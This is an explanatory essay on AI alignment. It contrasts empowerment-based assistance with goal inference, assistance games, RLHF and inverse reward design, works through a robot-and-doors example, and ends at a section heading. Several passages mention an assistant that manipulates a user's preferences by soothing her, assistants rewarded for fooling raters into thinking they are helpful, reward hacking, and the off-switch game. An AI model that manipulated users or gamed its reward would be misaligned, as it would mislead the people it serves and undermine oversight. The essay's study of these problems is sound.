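# Preserving Human Choice Instead of Inferring Human Values in AI Alignment

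## Helping people whose aims are unknown

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Most methods build a model of those wants from people's behaviour, ratings or stated wishes, and then have the system act on the model. Researchers call this value learning. In a smaller line of work, the AI system instead protects or expands what a person can do and lets them choose their own goals.

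*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces its work on assistive robots with a drawing that illustrates the difference. A person in a hallway wants to get into one of the rooms, and a robot controls the four shut doors but does not know which room the person wants. Door A is too small for the person, door B leads to one room, and doors C and D both lead to another. The person wants the room behind C, but a robot that tries to guess the aim settles on B.

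The robot could guess from the way the person is walking. It could ask, which works if the person knows the answer and the robot can understand it. Or it could open B and C and let the person walk through whichever they like. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because the person cannot fit through A and can already reach the room behind D. The robot should therefore consider the person's option set, meaning the outcomes the person could bring about from where they now stand, rather than the number of open doors. If only rooms count as outcomes, that set has two members whether the robot opens just B and C or all four doors.

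The example favors the robot that opens both doors, because opening door B does no harm to a person who wants C. If the robot had enough battery to open only one door, either choice would give the person one room, so counting rooms would not help it choose. It would again have to guess or ask what the person wants. Even when it can open both doors, the robot needs to know how wide the person is, where each door leads, and that C and D lead to the same place. However, none of this seems to be knowledge of what the person values.

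### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the hallway, it includes where the person and the robot are and which doors are open. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as taking a step or opening a door. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If the person wants to be in the room behind C, the simplest reward function assigns 1 to every state in which they are there and 0 to all others.

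In symbols, *s* is a state, aᴴ is a human action and aᴿ is a robot action. The human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s) is the probability that the human takes action aᴴ in state *s*, and the robot's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | s) is defined the same way. The transition function P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after both act in state *s*. Given a reward function R(s), the usual planning problem is to find the policy that maximizes the expected value of R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … over some number of steps.

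The robot in the hallway doesn't know the person's R, but it can represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution over goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a goal as the set of states in which the person would count it as attained, so "get into the room behind C" is the set of all states with the person in that room. Write *g* for a goal and b(g) for the probability the robot gives it. If the robot considers only the two rooms, then b(B) + b(C) = 1, and no choice of those two numbers is right if the person wants to stay in the hallway. This problem is called misspecification, which means that the truth lies outside the set of possibilities the model includes.

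A robot that ignores b(g) altogether still has a reward function of its own. Du and colleagues gave theirs the form

R(s) = R₀(s) + c · E(s)

where R₀ covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, E(s) measures how much control the person has over what happens next, and *c* is a weight of zero or more. The person's goal appears nowhere in it. When researchers in this area write of assistance "without inferring rewards", they mean that the robot has no model of the *person's* reward function. The designers still have to choose what the robot maximises.

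### What it means for a model of values to be "fixed"

Critics often complain that value learning treats human values as fixed. "Fixed" covers at least three assumptions, and a method can make one without the others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the problems of a moving target, finding out what people actually want, and deciding whose or which values should be the target.

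One assumption is that values do not change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences with a single, static reward function. Their example is Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A static reward function can represent only one version of Alice's preferences, so someone has to choose which. The assistant may also have influenced the change. Carroll and colleagues describe a version trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, which learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than nagging her about vegetables. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats preferences as something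 people construct through interaction, so that the system helps to produce the signals it learns from.

Another assumption is that a finite body of evidence could settle what a person values. Suppose the person in the hallway has gone to room C every morning for a year. They may love the room, or they may have found B locked every time they tried it. Another year of the same record would not show which explanation is right, though unlocking B might. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the stronger claim that *no* amount of further behavioural data would be enough. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep moral commitment or a whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and the recorded choice is identical in each case. Spizzirri sees a logical gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose. That seems right, but it is most serious for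 a designer who treats the learned model as an authority on what is good. A designer who only wants to know which room the person is after has a more modest problem, which better evidence can at least reduce.

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts out unsure what that function is and learns about it over time. Heitzig and Potham point out that, despite this initial uncertainty, the approach requires a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable.

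The last assumption is that one scale serves everyone. If a second person is asleep in room B, a single scale has to set how much that person's sleep is worth relative to the first person's getting through the door. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual theoretical form of this idea to the economist John Harsanyi. It is a weighted sum, U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …, with one term for each person. The paper finds a similar approach in practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, because developers typically pool the judgements of many labellers. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, doubts that even a single person has one scale. On Berlin's view, liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there is no correct set of weights to discover.

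Critics often make several of these complaints at once. For example, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods of fine-tuning language models for treating preferences as homogeneous and static. These problems need different fixes. A company that retrains its model on fresh ratings every week does something about change over time, but it still puts all preferences on a single scale.

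Opening B and C works well when the person changes their mind halfway down the hallway, or when the robot has too little evidence to tell the rooms apart. It doesn't help with the sleeper, because opening B gives one person more options but may spoil the sleeper's morning, and a measure of one person's choice has no rule for weighing one against the other.

### Caution, replacement and the value of choice

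People who recommend keeping options open can mean quite different things by it.

The most modest version is the rule that, while the robot is unsure what the person wants, it should avoid shutting off things the person might turn out to want. Someone who fully accepts value learning can agree with this. The robot opens both doors because b(g) is spread over two rooms, and once the person says "C, please", it no longer has that reason to keep B open. Du and colleagues make a similar suggestion when they recommend their method for cases where inferring the goal is too hard or acting on a wrong goal is too risky, and they propose hybrids of the two approaches. But the rule applies only while the robot is uncertain, so it gives no protection in some of the cases where a person most needs it, such as when the robot is wrongly convinced that the person wants B.

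A bolder claim is that a measure of choice can *replace* the model of what the person wants. There is then no trigger that could fail, because the robot widens the person's options whether or not it could have guessed the aim. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares such a system to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter rather than prescribing the best outcome. Its method assumes that a human acts in the environment, but not that the human's actions optimise anything. Heitzig and Potham's method requires more. Their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goal, but it needs a model of how people would behave given each possible goal and an understanding of how the world responds to actions. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful.

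The replacement claim is rightly called a "hypothesis" because it is largely a prediction that people will achieve their aims if a robot widens their options. The prediction can fail when the measure of options counts the wrong things. For example, a robot that only counts rooms would open a passage to five broom cupboards rather than door C.

The third claim, an ethical one, is that a person's ability to choose is good in itself, even if the robot knows the person's aim perfectly. In Du and colleagues' second hallway example, heavy objects block the way, and the robot can either clear a path or carry the person to the far end. The person arrives either way, so a reward function that scores only arrival gives no reason to prefer clearing the path. Someone who values the person's agency does have a reason to prefer it, although Du and colleagues acknowledge that either option may be appropriate,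 depending on the context.

Heitzig and Potham hold that each of the main ethical traditions, whether based on consequences, duties to persons, or virtue, can support a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a related position by describing a good assistant. When someone faces a hard choice between options that seem incomparable, the ideal assistant helps them make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best. But it also respects other people and may refuse a request to harm them. This ideal rests on values, as does any ethical defense of keeping options open, which is why the forum post *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment* calls the attempt to be value-agnostic "kind of paradoxical".

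The replacement claim and the ethical claim are easy to confuse, but they need separate support. Du and colleagues combine the first with something close to the second when they write that agents can help people "without inferring their goals or limiting their autonomy". If people reach their goals more often with a robot that ignores those goals, that is evidence for replacement, at least in that setting, but not evidence that autonomy matters apart from reaching goals. Likewise, a convincing argument for autonomy would not show that a count of reachable rooms, or any more sophisticated formula, measures it.

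### Origins of the approach

The best-known formal measure of choice is empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for a general utility function, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every artificial creature and task. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all make more actions possible, and that strong players of the board game Othello look for positions with many available moves. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), sets out the same idea. In this early work, the agent tries to maintain its own control and does not try to help anyone else.

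In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) sought a substitute for the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid a robot to harm people but depend on the robot understanding "harm", a word that is hard to define. One of their proposals is a robot that chooses its actions to raise the *human's* empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that cannot damage the robot blocks the person's way, and the person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. Salge and Polani quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", but they present their proposal as a heuristic, not a complete ethics for robots. They acknowledge that the robot needs a model of what the person can sense and do, and that it looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it may protect a freedom now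 that leaves the person with less freedom later.

Du and colleagues then made the person's empowerment part of what a robot learns to maximise, compared the result with goal inference, and tested a simplified version with human users. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaced the most control a person could have with the control they exert given how they actually behave, which it calls effective empowerment. Heitzig and Potham have since objected to measuring empowerment as an amount of information, because that amount has no clear meaning in terms of what people can achieve. They instead measure how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably, then combine this measure across a whole population.

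## Inferring goals and asking for preferences

A robot that does not know which room a person wants to reach can watch where they walk, or it can ask. Researchers formalize watching as goal inference and asking as preference elicitation. Developers use a form of preference elicitation to train today's language-model assistants.

### Inferring a goal from a few steps

Goal inference starts with a list of candidate goals, a probability b(g) for each, and a model of how a person with each goal would act. The usual model assumes that people are *noisily rational*: they tend to choose actions that serve their goal, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In symbols,

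πᴴ(aᴴ | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ, g)) / Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

Here Q(s, aᴴ, g) is the expected reward for a person with goal *g* who takes action aᴴ in state *s* and acts sensibly afterward. The sum is over all the actions available to them. β sets how rational the robot assumes the person is. At β = 0 the person would act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best action.

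When the person acts, the robot updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new b(g) = b(g) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, g) / Σ_g′ b(g′) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, g′)

Suppose the robot in the hallway considers only rooms B and C and gives each a probability of 0.5. The person steps left, which someone heading for B would do with probability 0.7 and someone heading for C with probability 0.4. The probability of B is now (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.64. After three such steps it is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.4³), or about 0.84. The result also depends on β. If the only alternative each time was a step to the right, a robot that assumed twice the β would reach about 0.95 after the same three steps.

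Now suppose the person is going to read a noticeboard beside door B, a goal that isn't on the robot's list. They take the same three steps, so the robot again gives B a probability of 0.84. Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals, so any probability C loses goes to B. If the noticeboard had been on the list, with the same starting probability as each room and a 0.9 chance of producing each step, it would have ended at 0.64 and B at 0.30. Checking whether any listed goal predicts the person's movements well wouldn't reveal the missing goal, because B predicts them fairly well.

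Du and colleagues found a worse version of this problem in a simulation where a robot had to infer a person's goal and move heavy blocks around a grid to help them reach it. When the robot was mistaken or uncertain, it sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the robot nothing more to learn from, and the two stayed stuck until time ran out. When the robot had only two possible goals to consider, one of them correct, its inference succeeded every time.

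### Inverse reinforcement learning

A destination is a simple goal. Someone crossing a room may also care about avoiding the wet floor and not waking the dog, and a reward function can give weight to all of these. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual planning problem by starting from a person's behaviour and looking for the reward function it optimises. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Early methods picked one by a rule of thumb, while Bayesian methods assign each a probability, often using the noisily rational formula.

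Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person behaves as they would if the robot were not there. Someone making coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than someone who slows down, shows it where the spare beans are, and lets it try the machine even if the first cup is bad.

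### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person and the robot as two players in an assistance game. They write the reward function as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ describes what the person wants and stays fixed throughout the game. The robot has only a probability distribution over θ. Both players receive the same reward at every step, so the robot does well only if the person does well by the person's own standard.

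Their example is an office-supplies workshop. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot interprets the choice accordingly. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even though the reward function has no term for teaching.

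Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task. A simulated human guided a robot around a map, and the robot then had to earn reward on its own. The robot estimated the reward function better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. A demonstrator trying to collect the most reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. However, the simulated teacher knew how the robot would interpret its movements, and real people may not know this.

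The same shared reward gives the robot a reason to ask or wait. Suppose it has enough battery to open one door, and the person gets 1 if it opens the right one and 0 otherwise. If B and C are equally likely, opening one at once gives an expected reward of 0.5. If the robot waits one step and then opens the likelier door, it will be right 65% of the time. A truthful answer to a question would make it right every time, so asking is worthwhile if bothering the person lowers the reward by less than the answer raises it.

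After three steps towards B, the expected reward from opening B is 0.84. Waiting for a fourth step wouldn't help, because even a step the other way would leave B more likely than C. Asking could raise the expected reward to 1, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.16. Similar reasoning applies to the off-switch game, in which a person can shut the robot down.

This is attractive because the designers do not have to add a rule making the robot defer to people. But the robot calculates the value of a question from its own probabilities, so the error that makes a question necessary also makes the robot undervalue asking it. In the noticeboard case, the robot also assigns 0.84 to B, so if asking lowers its payoff by 0.2, it opens B without asking.

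### Larger assistance games

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything the person might want and everything the robot might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational. Research still stayed with small grids and around ten or fewer possible reward functions until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a player build a house without being shown the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

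A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this task. It learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks that an uninformed assistant places are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a neural network to estimate which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next, and a search procedure to plan from those estimates. With a simulated player, their assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. When Laidlaw's assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others in the row.

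The project also tested the noisily rational model against real behaviour. A simulated player trained on roughly that assumption predicted people's actions badly and finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best assistants came from a simulated player that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. To build that player, Laidlaw and colleagues had to record 18 sessions with five participants. A comparable model of how people pursue their aims in general would be far harder to build.

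The results are good evidence that goal inference can work even with a very long list of possible goals. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the list leaves out the right goal. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and nobody in the study had a different kind of goal, such as digging a moat.

### Learning from comparisons

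People often recognise what they want more easily than they can demonstrate it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. The person chose the better clip, rated them equal or said they couldn't be compared. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while the robot learned to maximise it. With about an hour of human feedback, the robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe with a hand-written reward function.

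To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two items have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that someone prefers item 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the noisily rational formula again, with two options and β set to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the first item 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for the chosen item. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

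They trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This was a crude substitute for choosing the most useful questions, and it made performance worse on some tasks. They describe the method as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

Developers of language models replaced the clips with written answers, and the network that scores them is called a *reward model*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with revisions up to November 2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. They then train a reward model on comparisons between answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Finally, they use reinforcement learning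 to make the language model produce answers that score highly.

By 2025 and 2026, preference-based training had become one stage among several. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model mostly on such problems and added preference-based reward models in the last stage. In some newer recipes, developers train specialist models for different fields and then teach a single model to imitate all of them.

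Much of the feedback no longer comes directly from people. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, such as whether an answer encourages violence. Lambert says the balance of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is not public.

Another newer method scores each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model often writes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rubrics are appealing because a comparison reduces every criterion to one choice and doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer. A rubric makes the standard easier to inspect but doesn't make it the user's own, since someone still has to choose the weights, such as 2 for brevity and 5 for accuracy.

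These methods learn what raters, judges or rubric writers consider a good answer. They do not by themselves give the model a probability distribution over what *this* user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking questions or hedging. They add that raters can be fooled, so an assistant is rewarded for seeming helpful, whether or not it is. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gets no reward for fooling them.

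### Clarifying questions

Language models have asked few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, were also old by 2026. But *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice, despite several methods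 for training models to ask.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It appeared to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as it had interpreted it.

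The alternative, REVOIR, applies the one-door calculation to conversation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each one. It then simulates the user's reply to a possible question and estimates how much that reply would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This differs from choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most. A robot could learn a lot about a person's plans by asking which chair in room B they like, and still not know which door to open.

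On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could correct a bad answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction also provides information. These results show that asking selectively helps, at least when language models play the users, as they did in all these tests. Real people may give vague answers, lose patience or not know what they want. The system also depends on a short list of interpretations, though it can propose new ones after each message.

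### "Just ask" and Armstrong's reply

The best argument for these methods is that a machine need not work out human values in advance. In the forum post *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Stuart Armstrong reports a version of this argument from Rohin Shah, a fellow alignment researcher. In Shah's view, a well-motivated system can ask people what they prefer and present the options and their consequences informatively. If people's answers would depend on the wording, the system can ask how they would like the question worded. Armstrong compares the idea to a scaled-up version of informed consent.

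Asking people what they want deals with several of the difficulties above. The person bound for the noticeboard can say so, even if the robot had never considered that destination. Someone who changes their mind can give a new answer. The robot can also leave the hardest judgements to the person, who doesn't need a complete theory of their own values to choose C.

Armstrong objects that the system decides when to ask, which options to mention and how to describe their consequences. If the robot asks "B or C?", it has already left out the noticeboard. If it mentions that C is warm but not that B has the better view, it may get the answer it expected. This can happen without bad intentions, because every question has to be worded somehow and every summary omits something. Lambert notes that even how choices are displayed visually influences what people prefer.

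Deciding when to ask is difficult too. In Armstrong's example, a robot's question "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually pointless, but it is vitally important if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. A robot that asks about every movement is useless, but to ask only about the important ones, it has to know what people think is important. Armstrong argues that each part of good questioning, including choosing when to ask *how* to ask, is much easier for a system that already knows people's preferences, and may be impossible otherwise.

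A commenter on the post replied that Alice can ask Bob sensible questions without knowing all his values. The commenter thought she could probably even help an alien, making some mistakes but causing no catastrophe. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that Alice would need a theory of how the alien's mind works before she could interpret its answers or avoid manipulating it. The commenter answered that she would first learn how its mind works, and act very cautiously until she had.

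The commenter seems right about ordinary requests. A system needs only everyday knowledge, not a full model of anyone's values, to recognize that people care about the cat. Armstrong's objection is much stronger when a system can predict which wording will produce which answer. A system rewarded for approval then has an incentive to choose the wording that gets a "yes". The shared reward of an assistance game removes that incentive, but the system still needs an accurate model of how wording affects people, or it will mistake the effect of a leading question for a preference.

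## Inverse reward design and penalties for lost options

A designer can also write a goal as a reward function, and most systems maximise exactly what the designer wrote. This goes wrong when the designer forgets something, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about the one the designer meant. Side-effect penalties lower the robot's reward when it closes off options, in case one of them turns out to matter, and don't require inferring what the designer meant.

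### A written goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt paths and grass lawns. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. The robot later works somewhere with lava, which Alice had not considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may go straight through it.

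Alice chose her reward function because it made the robot behave well in the places she was thinking of. It is therefore good evidence about how she feels about grass and no evidence about how she feels about lava. To put this in symbols, let φ be a list of features of a path, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and let a reward function be a list of weights *w*, so that the path's reward is w·φ. Alice wrote the weights w̃, called the *proxy*, but meant the weights *w*. A robot that follows w̃ in the training environment takes paths with average features φ̃. The probability that Alice would write w̃ if she meant *w* is

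P(w̃ | w) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

This is the noisily rational formula again, but the person is now choosing a reward function instead of a step, and β sets how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. Z(w) adds up the same expression for every proxy she could have written, each with its own φ̃. Without it, a reward function that scored every path highly would look likely whatever Alice wrote. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's beliefs about what she meant:

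P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

Suppose Alice is equally likely to mind grass or not, and she could have written either "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". On the training map, going around the grass is worth 2 to her if she minds it and 1 if she doesn't, and the values for cutting across are reversed. With β at 1, she would write "avoid grass" with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73, if she minds, and 0.27 if she doesn't. A robot that reads "avoid grass" can be 73% sure that she minds.

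No training path touches lava, so the lava feature is zero in every φ̃. Changing the weight on lava therefore changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. The robot can infer which parts of the written goal to trust, but its beliefs about the value of lava stay the same as before the inference.

Z(w) is slow to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies. In the second, the robot works out how it would have behaved in training, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

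### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often robots that used inverse reward design entered lava, compared with a robot that took the proxy literally.

In two simple versions, the robot could tell the terrains apart. One tested whether it would walk into lava, which the proxy did not penalise. The other gave it two sensors whose readings matched throughout training but differed on lava, where one registered grass and the other registered the target. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava because one sensor registered a target there. The robot using inverse reward design could not tell which sensor Alice had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors registered.

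In two harder versions, the robot could observe the terrain only through 50 numerical readings, none of which stood for "lava". In one, the simulated designer fitted a reward function directly to the readings from 1,000 examples of safe terrain. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. Inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of lava in the simple versions and still helped in the harder ones. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because it was quite likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

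Lavaland is a favourable test because the only unfamiliar thing in it is deadly, so a robot that avoided everything new would also have scored well. No human designers took part. The experimenters picked the proxies at random in the simple versions and set them by hand in the others. The experiment shows that the inference can identify what the designer overlooked, at least in a small world, but it does not show that real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

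### Averages and worst cases

Two robots that make the same inference from the same proxy reward can act differently around lava, depending on how they plan under uncertainty. Suppose both estimate that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −3, 0 or +3, and that a detour is worth −2. The average value of crossing is 0, which is better than −2, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. A robot that guards against the worst case compares −3 with −2 and takes the detour.

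Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix that planning for the average over many reward functions is equivalent to planning with one average reward function, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the plan. An averaging robot can still be careful if it initially expects unfamiliar things to be bad. If it thought crossing was worth −9, 0 or 0, the average would be −3 and it would take the detour. But that caution comes from its prior beliefs, not from Alice's reward function.

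Worst-case planning can make the robot miss good outcomes. If the true reward for crossing is +3, the robot gets 5 less by taking the detour, and it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Worst-case planning also doesn't guarantee caution. If the detour reduces reward by 4, both robots cross.

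The worst case also depends on where the zero point is set. Suppose the software scores each option relative to crossing the lava. Crossing is then worth 0 under all three possibilities, and the detour is worth +1, −2 or −5. Alice's possible preferences haven't changed, but the worst case for the detour is now −5, so the cautious robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared each path with a reference point. They tried the robot's starting state, the average features of its training paths, and a measure of how much reward the map offered overall. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

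Inverse Reward Design also compares using one worst reward function for a whole path with choosing a new one at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it worked better with a limited sample of reward functions. To avoid both lava and another hazard, it needs only one function in the sample that penalizes lava and another that penalizes the other hazard, whereas the whole-path version needs a single function that penalizes both.

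### What inverse reward design takes for granted

Misspecification is a problem here too. If the robot described terrain only by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2018 follow-up, allows any set of possible reward functions over which Bayesian inference is feasible, not just weighted sums of features. But it still assumes that the proxy produces roughly the right behaviour in training.

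Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, object to that assumption. Suppose a vase stood on the shortest path in the training environment and Alice forgot to penalise breaking it. A robot that follows her proxy breaks the vase in training. Inverse reward design then treats the omission as evidence that she doesn't mind, because it assumes she checked that the proxy worked there. The method guards against things that were absent when the designer wrote the goal, but it can make the robot more confident in a mistake she made about things that were present.

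Like inverse reward design, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy as a random signal of the true reward. But it assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is given, so it can't use the setting Alice had in mind as a clue, which inverse reward design relies on. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning. It looks for the policy that does best under the most damaging reward function that is still correlated with the proxy. In several environments, its policies performed better in the worst case than those of earlier methods.

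*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models the true reward as the proxy plus a correction learned from people's preferences. The training favours corrections where the proxy gives a high reward to something people dislike, and otherwise leaves the designer's proxy unchanged. This could repair the omission of the vase, which inverse reward design cannot do. It helps less with lava if none of the comparisons people make involve lava.

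### Relative reachability

A side-effect penalty needs no account of what Alice meant. Krakovna and colleagues give the robot a total reward of

r(s, a) − λ · d(s_now; s_base)

where *r* is the task reward as written, s_now is the state after the robot acts, and s_base is a *baseline*, a state that stands for how things would otherwise have been. The function *d* measures how far the robot has departed from the baseline, and λ sets how much this matters. A suitable λ makes a robot walk around a vase, which costs only a little time, but lets it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

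An obvious choice for *d* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Once the robot has done one irreversible thing, however, this penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability counts what else the robot has lost. Let reach(x, y) be γⁿ, where *n* is the fewest steps from state *x* to state *y* and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts distant states. If *y* is out of reach, the value is 0. In a world with chance events, it is the expected value under the best policy. Then

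d(s_now; s_base) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(reach(s_base, y) − reach(s_now, y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. Consider a room with three vases, each whole or broken, and set γ to 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking a second raises it to 3/4, and a third to 7/8. Each broken vase adds to the penalty, but less than the one before, which is a consequence of averaging over states and probably not how the owner feels about the vases.

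Because the formula compares states one by one, it counts the loss of a particular option even if the robot creates another. A penalty for a fall in empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of control, would not always count that loss. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The amount of control may stay the same even though the vase is about to break.

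### The choice of baseline

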